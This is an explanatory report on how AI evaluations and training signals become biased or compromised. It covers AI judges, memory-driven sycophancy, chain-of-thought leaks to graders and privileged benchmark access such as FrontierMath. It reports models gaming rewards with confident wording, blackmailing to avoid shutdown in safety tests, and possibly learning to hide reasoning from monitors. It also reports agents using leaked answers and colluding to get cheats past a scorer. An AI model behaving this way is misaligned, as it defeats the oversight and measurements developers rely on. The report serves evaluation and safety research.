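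| Reviewer | What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original conversation | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review | Original conversation and first review | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Finished work only | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Finished work and original request | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Finished work only | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Finished work and original request | 32.3% |
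| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Finished work only | 27.0% |

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that Claude's review in a fresh conversation was clearly better than its second review in the original conversation, but not significantly different from its other reviews. Song had originally reported that the fresh review was also better than a first review in the same conversation, but that difference was no longer significant after Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified.

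The small benefit of a fresh context in Song's experiment seems to conflict with the results of Khullar and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Song's reviewers had to list specific errors, whereas the judges in the other study gave a single rating, which may leave more room for leniency. The scoring program could also have scored the fresh Claude reviews too low, because it matched keywords in Korean and many of those reviews were in English.

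Changing the model affected which errors the reviewer found more than clearing the conversation did. Two fresh Claude reviews both caught, on average, 52% of the errors that at least one of them caught. This overlap was 60% between a fresh Claude review and one in the original conversation, and 46% between a fresh Claude review and one by GPT-5.4. Claude therefore missed much the same errors whether or not the conversation was cleared.

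One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found about 52% on almost the same set of work, which was not significantly different from the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

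Song never showed the original conversation to the GPT or Gemini reviewers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two barriers. Khullar and colleagues varied both authorship and the position of the work, and in their coding tests either a fresh conversation or a different author alone prevented most of the bias. But using a different model doesn't prevent every bias that a shared history can cause. None of the judges tested by Kapetanovic and colleagues had written the texts, yet an earlier score still lowered most of their ratings. Sending a tutor's entire conversation to another company's grader would not prevent this effect in a school.

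A fresh context has the opposite weakness of leaving the model's own preferences in place. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models generated medical conversations and then ranked them against competing ones. As a group, the models ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges ranked them. This held for conversations of two, four, six and eight turns, with no consistent trend with length. Individual models differed, and Claude Opus scored its own work more harshly than outside judges did.

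Clearing the context takes so little effort that it is worth doing even when the judge is a different model. A second model is worth using when the first has blind spots that matter and the second is at least as capable.

### When a new chat remembers the old one

A new chat doesn't guarantee a fresh context. Many AI products store notes about their users and insert them into later conversations. A tutor might record that a student is advanced or prefers a certain method, and a grader in the same product could read that note before marking the student's work.

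*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,600 tasks for this kind of carry-over. A user makes a claim in one chat, and the agent accepts it and writes it into memory. In a later chat, the agent can't see the original conversation but relies on what it wrote. Anyone who checked only the later chat's visible messages could not tell where an error came from.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems with five model families on conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, was up to 40% higher when the models used a memory system than when they had the full conversation in context. The likely reason is that the memory systems saved short extracts from what the user had written, which kept the misconception but lost the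 correction.

A note about the student's expertise could be a particular problem for grading. In *PersistBench* (2026), when stored notes described the user as an expert in a subject, models tended to repeat that user's earlier opinions, even when the opinions were clearly wrong and the new question didn't mention them.

These three studies tested ordinary answers, not grades, so they don't show how much a tutor's memory would change a student's mark. The anchoring results make some effect plausible if the notes include earlier scores. A school can test for it by having the product grade the same essays twice, once from the student's account and once from an account with no history. Bensal and colleagues greatly reduced sycophancy by changing how their memory systems worked, without making them worse at recalling facts. A grader rarely needs to remember the student, so the product could switch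 memory off for grading.

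## When the judge's signal or test material reaches training

A judge may overrate finished work, but its scores change the model only if a developer trains on them. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a judge or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the score the reward, and they call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

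### Training on a judge's answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K without using any correct answers. The model also served as the judge, with the same weights that training was updating. It read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

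At first this worked about as well as training with an answer key. Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90% with either method, so a judge with no independence can still be a useful teacher. But when training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. Solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or including the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The judge accepted them even when they were wrong.

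Theory would predict the late collapse, because a learner near the limit of its ability has little left to gain except from the judge's errors. Training compares each solution's reward with the average for other solutions to the same problem. If the judge gives one correct solution a 90% "Yes" and another 99%, training favours the second, even if it adds only a confident closing sentence.

Using a different judge did not solve the problem. In shorter runs, a frozen copy of the original model performed much like the judge that kept changing, and with frozen SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 models as judge, accuracy peaked and then began to fall. A panel of the learner and three frozen models from other developers gave a smoother reward, but accuracy still collapsed in a long run. The learner had found templates that most of the panel accepted.

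Giving the judge the correct answers to some of the problems did work. With answers to 10% of them, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward probably helps too, because raising the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1, whereas lowering it to 0.1% when the judge can see that an answer is wrong subtracts almost 7. One such problem in a hundred could therefore offset most of what persuasive wording gains on the others.

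This result is encouraging for subjects with an answer key, though it comes from one small model and one kind of arithmetic. Essays have no correct answer to show the judge. Stopping training before accuracy falls also requires some true answers, because the drop doesn't show up in the reward.

### Tricks that work on new questions

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found the same pattern in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where the reward rose as accuracy declined. Having models argue against each other in front of the judge reduced the problem, although the absolute effect was small. During one version of the debate training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

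The study also compared rewards on training problems with rewards on separate validation problems. The gap was much larger when an answer key supplied the reward than when an AI judge did. The smaller gap alone does not show that the AI judge was safer, because a trick that works on the judge regardless of the problem raises both rewards.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of exploit. If a judge wrongly accepts a particular answer, a student trained on its rewards can exploit the mistake only on that question, but the student can use a form of answer that the judge is too generous to on any question. The student also learned to refuse where several judges shared a doubt, and using a jury of judges did not prevent this. Rewarding the student for agreeing with the majority of its own answers worked as well as using an answer key and did not pass on the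 judges' blind spots. However, the trained student did no better than a majority vote of its answers before training.

Developers can't count on noticing these exploits by monitoring training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes testing a key part of the company's training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of them. In one example it did not reliably catch, the model stated a wrong answer confidently enough for a grader model to accept it, which is close to what happened in the arithmetic experiment.

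### Training on cases like the test

A developer can also train on material that resembles the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately for a set of Anthropic's safety tests in *Teaching Claude Why*. The tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

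The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios. An AI judge selected responses in which the model resisted the temptation, and the team fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Selecting responses with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this reward model, like Claude itself, was a poor judge of how to behave in such situations.

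Better examples cut the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. To produce them, the team had the model write its responses under extra instructions to consider its ethical obligations, then removed the instructions before training. Yet training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) on a separate automated audit, which looked for misbehaviour in other kinds of situations.

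An insensitive audit is unlikely to explain this result, because a model trained on a second dataset had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the same audit. In that dataset's conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself was never tempted. Training on them matched the improvement on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

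Anthropic also trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. The released models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

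Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Before the training, a 22% failure rate on the test was evidence of a broad problem. After it, the failure rate on the same test would have been 1%, leaving the developer with little sign of the problem, although the audit showed that the broad problem remained.

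### What the gap between two tests measures

The gain on an untouched test can be used to estimate the learner's true improvement, because training could not fit those questions. Any further gain on the trained-on test is inflation. If a model goes from 60 to 85 on the trained-on test and from 55 to 62 on the untouched one, the gains are 25 and 7 points, so the inflation is 18 points. Comparing only the final scores would give 23, because the model already scored five points lower on the untouched test before training.

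The subtraction works only if both tests measure the same quality on the same scale. Anthropic's scenarios and its audit do not share a scale, so the results show that the gain did not carry over, but not how many points of it were spurious. How much of the gain counts as spurious also depends on what the test is for. If a developer wants only to stop blackmail in situations like the tested ones, the fall from 22% to 1% is real. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one known trick, but they object to it here because they read the blackmail test as a sign of how Claude behaves more generally.

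The untouched test also needs independent marking, because a judge that marks both tests brings the same bias to both. Rentschler and Roberts avoided this by checking answers against a key. Accuracy was falling late in training, so none of the rise in reward then reflected better answers.

A judge can also overfit if its developers tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the researchers adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 cases until it agreed with human labels on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 software repositories, the judge agreed with the labels only 51.9% of the time using the same prompt. If the 15 cases were part of the 54, the judge matched the human label on 12 of them but on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The full-set figure would then overstate how often the judge agrees with human labels on new cases, because more than a quarter of the set had been used to tune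 it.

### When the answers are within reach

Test answers can also reach a learner by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that some early test runs gave AI agents access to folders that still contained the results of previous evaluations. Agents found the expected answers and used them. Across six sets of tests, the runs in which agents did this all scored 100%, whereas clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

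Access to answers does not always inflate a score this much. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected the model's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, after an improved check found more cases of unintended solutions. In the test with several cooperating agents, the check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the agents still got 8 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

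A leak during a test is easier to repair than one during training. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and Anthropic suspects that contamination inflated the result. Blocking a web page during the test would not fix this, because the model may have already learned the answers in training. To find out how much contamination raised the score, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without the answers or test it on new questions.

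### Graders that saw the chain of thought

Some of the best-documented failures at AI companies involve a different kind of test material, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Safety researchers read it for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm, so it serves as evidence about the model, much as a test score does.

The chain of thought is useful for this only if training does not reward the model for making it look good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* compares it to a private space where a model can think without being punished. If a grader reads a plan to cheat and lowers the reward, training may stop the cheating, or it may teach the model to leave the plan out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. Companies therefore try to keep the chain of thought away from the graders that set rewards.

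Anthropic reports that a technical error in some training environments gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases, that code included reward models. The error was limited to office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

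Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason covertly or keep secrets. When the company replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model performed no worse. This suggests that the model had not hidden useful information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. The check can't detect whether the model had learned to leave certain subjects out of its reasoning.

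Another check was less reassuring. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long chains of thought, up from about 0% for previous models. The exposure might have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and Opus 4.6 had been trained with the same error. Separating these causes would require a version of Mythos Preview trained without the error.

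*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes two earlier cases at Anthropic in which graders had access to a model's chain of thought (CoT). A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples in the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. Graders could also see the chain of thought of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

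Redwood estimates that checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have uncovered the larger error. If 8% of samples are affected, 100 random ones have a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. The check also works only if the person doing it knows that the chain of thought should not be there. Redwood does not treat these incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company was not relying heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring in its assessment of the risk.

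### OpenAI's exposure and Redwood's review

OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in May 2026. It had built a system that automatically detects when graders can see the chain of thought, and it found instances of this when it scanned earlier training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that 1.5% of training transcripts were affected for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

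OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done no substantial harm, and gave two main reasons. First, graders that could see the chain of thought agreed with those that could not about as often as two versions of the blind grader with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. Second, a general measure of how well the chain of thought reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

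OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately gave graders access to the chain of thought. All but one exposed more samples than were accidentally exposed while training any released model. The properties the researchers examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially.

Redwood calls the two main lines of evidence moderately strong. Its reviewer wrote that the investigation had removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. Together, the two lines of evidence rule out a large and obvious effect on the graders or on the general measure, but they are much less informative about small or rare effects. For example, if two blind graders with different instructions disagree 3% of the time, a comparison with them could easily miss a grader that changes its verdict in 1% of cases because of what it read.

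The review illustrates the danger with a hypothetical in which 0.1% of the affected transcripts contained reasoning that mentioned a goal of gaining power, and the grader lowered the reward only for those transcripts. The model might stop mentioning the goal while keeping it. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the general measure would not change. Redwood thinks it unlikely (about 3%) that the exposure led the models to suppress this or something similarly concerning. OpenAI staff also thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

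This scenario involves 0.1% of 1.5% of all transcripts, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Redwood argues that modern training runs are so large that even this fraction could amount to more training than was used in almost all published research on how quickly monitoring degrades. The corrected figure weakens the argument, but it is hard to tell by how much because OpenAI treats the size of its training runs as a commercial secret.

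Even in the hypothetical case, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt by the model to do something damaging, but earlier evidence that the model had such a goal would be lost. Redwood's conclusions also depend on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer found the published evidence reasonable for a reader who trusts the company and "absolutely not convincing" for one who assumes that it reported selectively.

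Other aspects of training may threaten this kind of evidence more than accidental exposure does. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both make models better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. They expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. Model-generated data could also pass on the effects of an old error. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some of the earliest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the graders would not remove habits that a new model inherits this way.

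### A model that helped to build its own evaluation

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively, through its programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It said the risk was not significant in this case, because its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

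The second half of that reply is partly circular, because some of the evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe came from evaluations that ran on software Opus 4.6 had worked on. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected more broadly that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation. However, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside organisations also tested the model, and the ARC Prize Foundation scored it on private puzzles. The puzzle scores are good evidence of the model's ability but weak evidence about its goals.

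A model can distort its own evaluation without bad intentions. Engineers usually look for bugs where a result seems wrong. If Opus 4.6 misunderstands a task and fails the test, it may examine the failure and conclude that the grading is wrong. A hurried engineer might accept its proposed correction, which would raise the score. Anthropic warned that teams under pressure may accept code changes they do not fully understand, and said it was developing safeguards.

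Learners can also target the scoring system without being asked to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another, and they spent much of their effort on learning how the evaluation scored them and getting cheats past the scorer.

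### What case reports can establish

These incidents show that barriers can fail even at companies that intended to keep them. A programming error exposed the chain of thought in some of Anthropic's training environments. Opus 4 had no firm barrier in the first place because priorities were unclear. Old results stayed in folders that agents could open, and under deadline pressure, a team let a model work on its own evaluation.

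The reports cannot show how often barriers fail. The figures of 8% and 1.5% are shares of the training within runs already known to be affected. Estimating the chance that a given run has a leak would require a count of all comparable runs, including those that nobody has checked. The reports are also not a random sample, because a company has to look for a failure, find it and decide to publish it. A company with many disclosed incidents may have worse barriers than its competitors, or it may detect more of its failures and be more open about them.

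When Redwood criticised Anthropic's repeated errors, it praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. OpenAI later ran a scan and found that some had reached graders. The absence of similar reports from other developers is therefore weak evidence that their barriers have held.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data with AI classifiers and count how often similar incidents occurred during training. METR also proposes removing specific parts of the data and studying how the model's behaviour changes. This would address a gap in most of the disclosures, which describe what leaked but include no version of the model trained without the leak.

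## Shared vendors, paid benchmarks and privileged access

Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own training systems for leaks, but they have less control over leaks through suppliers. Developers buy training data from outside companies and use outside benchmarks to compare their models, and sometimes one company supplies both.

### Data vendors that run leaderboards

Scale AI sells training data that experts have written or rated, and its customers include developers of language models. It also runs SEAL, a group of leaderboards that use secret questions to rank models on subjects such as coding and mathematics. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) trace such private leaderboards to a weakness of public tests, which is that models may have seen the questions in training. The makers of MMLU, for example, took questions from practice exams on the web, where developers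 also collect training data. A vendor that already employs experts is well placed to write questions that no model has seen.

Bansal and Maini see a conflict of interest in this business. A developer that buys both training data and evaluation is a client the vendor wants to keep, so the vendor has a reason to design tests that favor that client's strengths. It could do this without falsifying any scores. For example, if a client's model is good at geometry and weak at probability, it will rank higher on a mathematics test with more geometry.

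Even if a vendor is honest, its rankings can be biased by the tastes of its annotators, the people who write and rate answers for it. This is preference leakage with people in place of the AI judge. If the annotators like short answers that open with the conclusion, a client's model can learn that style from the training data they write and get higher scores for it when they rate its answers in a test.

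Bansal and Maini simulated the effect with two imaginary vendors, one using GPT-4o as its annotators and the other Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two fine-tuned models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model only 39.1% of the time.

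The bias was 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, which gives a preference leakage score of 11.7%. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini on the same questions was higher, at 18.4%. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess and converts win rates into ratings, GPT-4o rated its own student 7 points ahead and Claude rated its own student 81 points ahead, so the choice of vendor decided which student came first.

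The effect on a real leaderboard is probably smaller. A vendor has many annotators with different tastes, although shared guidelines make their answers more alike. Real developers also combine data from many sources, which dilutes the bias. The simulation doesn't test the commercial conflict. Bansal and Maini don't compare SEAL's rankings with Scale's client list either, so they identify a reason for bias but don't show that any client benefited from it.

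Scale's safeguards mainly protect the test questions. According to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Scale keeps its test sets unpublished, excludes models that may already have seen the prompts, and plans outside reviews. These measures don't stop the same annotators from shaping both the training data and the test. Preventing that would take separate groups of annotators with separate guidelines. Bansal and Maini would prefer separate organisations and public disclosure of each evaluator's financial ties. They compare the problem to conflicts of interest inside financial firms.

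### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI made FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed original problems. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors.

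On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its support. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew attention to how little the contributors had known. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing that OpenAI had funded the benchmark or that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was involved, but had not named it.

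Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising as a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with contributors, and promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start.

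The held-out set was weaker than it first appeared. Besiroglu had described it as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but OpenAI was to receive the questions and could then hire mathematicians to solve them. The set also wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's score, so nobody could have used it to check the result then.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Several commenters on the post thought this agreement did not address the larger risk. Even if it never trains on the problems, a company with its own copy of the test can use it to compare as many small models and unfinished versions as it likes, without the limits that the Ladder or a reusable holdout would set. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3.

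In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI had used its own copy of the benchmark to assess itself. Epoch later tested the released version of o3 and got a lower score. But according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's figure was probably an upper limit from a version that used more computing power. The lower score is therefore no evidence that access to the problems had inflated OpenAI's.

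### Comparing accessible and held-out problems

If access to the problems inflates a model's score, the model should do better on the accessible problems than on equally difficult held-out ones. Epoch published this comparison for two later OpenAI models. By then the benchmark had a base set (Tiers 1–3) and a harder set of research-level problems (Tier 4).

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of which were among the withheld 20. If access made no difference and the two sets were equally hard, about three of the eight would have come from the withheld set.

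Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives results for a stronger model, GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

When OpenAI had the solutions, the model did better on Tiers 1–3 but much worse on Tier 4. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the sets are too small to rule out a sizeable advantage. For Tiers 1–3, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. OpenAI had the questions for all the Tiers 1–3 problems, so even a difference of zero would not rule out a benefit from seeing them. The Tier 4 comparison is cleaner because Epoch withheld both questions and solutions.

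A more informative test would run other developers' models on the same two sets. Only OpenAI had access, so a gap in a Claude or Gemini model's scores would have to come from something else, such as a difference in difficulty. If Claude also scored 10 points lower on the held-out part of Tiers 1–3, access would probably not explain the gap for GPT-5.4 Pro. If Claude scored the same on both parts, there would be reason to suspect that GPT-5.4 Pro's score was inflated.

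### Errors and saturation

OpenAI's access helped the benchmark in at least one way. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI's testing found more errors in FrontierMath than expected. Epoch then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked.

The audit led to a new version in June 2026. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The new version has 338 problems, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

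Letting a developer report errors in a test can bias it, because the developer's engineers will look hardest at problems their own model appears to get wrong. That risk is lower when another company's model searches for errors and mathematicians confirm them. The old errors could also help researchers look for contamination, because a model that had learned the answer key would tend to repeat its mistakes. Researchers could count how often OpenAI's older models did so and compare that with the rate for models from companies without access, since a model that hasn't seen the answers can still make the same mistake as a problem's author.

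By September 2026, leading models could solve nearly all of Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 98%, rounded from 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already solved 37 of the 41 problems (90.2%) when Anthropic had no access to them, so a very high score did not require privileged access. Access could still have affected the ranking, but GPT-6 Astra leads by only three problems, which could easily be chance. The best models now solve almost every problem, so the benchmark can hardly separate them, regardless of which developers have seen the questions.

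### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Access can be unequal even when nobody knows the questions in advance. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The test is hard to memorise because the prompts keep changing. But according to Truong and colleagues, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the strongest.

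The best of 27 scores is likely to be partly luck, as on any reused test. Suppose the versions are equally good and each gets 1,000 votes against opponents of equal and known strength. Chance alone gives each rating a standard deviation of about 11 Elo points. The highest of the 27 ratings is on average two standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would look about 22 points better than it is. A competitor that submitted only one model would not get this advantage.

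Some of the gain from testing many versions is real if the versions differ in quality, and picking the version that people prefer is a reasonable way to develop a product. The leaderboard's operators can remove the inflation by discarding the votes from private testing and rating the released model on new ones. They could also publish how many versions each company tried, or make the comparison fairer by letting every company test the same maximum number.

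The platform has other inequalities besides private testing. Truong and colleagues report that proprietary models appear in a disproportionate share of the comparisons and stay on the platform longer than models with downloadable weights. They cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in which Singh and colleagues found that these differences distort the results and help the leading companies stay ahead.

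Frequent appearances can help a developer by making its model's rating more precise, which does not inflate the rating on average. They may also show the developer more of the questions LMArena's visitors ask, because a proprietary model usually runs on its developer's own servers. Training on those questions could make the model better at answering similar ones. The model would then be more useful to LMArena's visitors, but its rating would be inflated for customers who read it as a measure of general ability. Bansal and Maini raise a similar concern about LMArena's public data, which later models can train on.

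The 27 versions and the uneven sampling show that large companies could have gained an advantage. How much Llama 4 gained depends on how much the 27 versions really differed and how many votes each received. The 22 points in the example would be too high if the platform collected many more votes per version, and too low if it collected fewer.

### Secret questions and public methods

If a benchmark's owner publishes its questions, developers can train on them, by accident or on purpose. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Keeping the questions secret prevents such training, but outsiders then have to trust whoever wrote the questions and marked the answers.

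Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content secret and publishing its design, much as the makers of the SAT do. The content is the questions, the answer key, and the rules for marking answers and combining the marks into a score. The design is an explanation of what the test is supposed to measure, with evidence that it does. Truong and colleagues rated four AI benchmarks on both.

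| Benchmark | Secrecy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRVT, a face recognition test run by the US standards institute NIST | Medium to high | Moderate | High |
| Scale AI's SEAL | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| LMArena | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |
| Stanford's HELM | Low | High | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They suggest that openness isn't the only source of trust, since NIST publishes less about its design than Stanford does but gets the same rating for trust. Truong and colleagues say NIST is credible largely because it is a government institute with no commercial stake in the results. If they are right, Scale could publish much more about SEAL and still be less trusted than NIST as long as it sells training data to the companies it ranks.

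Besides preventing memorisation, secrecy may discourage developers from focusing on only some of the skills a benchmark tests. Truong and colleagues draw on an economic model by Ederer and colleagues in which an evaluator announces two possible ways of weighting a set of performance measures, then chooses between them at random. A risk-averse worker who doesn't know which measures will count most spreads effort across all of them. By analogy, a developer that doesn't know how a benchmark weights coding and mathematics has less reason to neglect either. The result depends on the worker knowing more than the evaluator about which measures are easiest to improve, as AI developers plausibly do.

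But secret weights also make it easier for a dishonest evaluator to favour a client, because it could wait for the results and then choose weights that put the client first. A published design would not reveal this, because the weights count as content. The evaluator could prevent it by giving the questions and weights to an independent party before testing begins, and publishing them once it retires the questions. Outsiders could then check whether the test matched its stated design, though only after people had acted on the scores.

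Truong and colleagues' proposal would not by itself have prevented the FrontierMath dispute. Epoch AI kept most of the problems from the public and described in a paper what they were meant to test, but the public did not know which company had paid for the problems and could see the solutions. A benchmark with secret questions also needs a public list of who has access to them. Epoch now links to a conflict-of-interest statement from FrontierMath's page.

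Even a complete list can't cover every way to get the questions. Truong and colleagues point out that an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send every question there, where the developer could record it. A student who takes the SAT, by contrast, leaves with only what they remember. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly. The sealed environment that Isaac and colleagues describe is a technical alternative.

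### Problems nobody has solved

An evaluator can also avoid the need to keep answers secret by asking questions that have no known answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems that Epoch launched in July 2026 and owns outright. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, but OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

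A buyer can practise against the verifier as often as it likes. On most tests this would inflate the score, but a correct solution to an open problem is a discovery however many attempts it took. Some verifiers, though, accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof, and unlimited attempts make it more likely that a model will find a wrong answer that passes. Epoch guards against this by having a mathematician confirm each solution before counting it. Paid access could still give OpenAI a head start over companies that haven't bought it.

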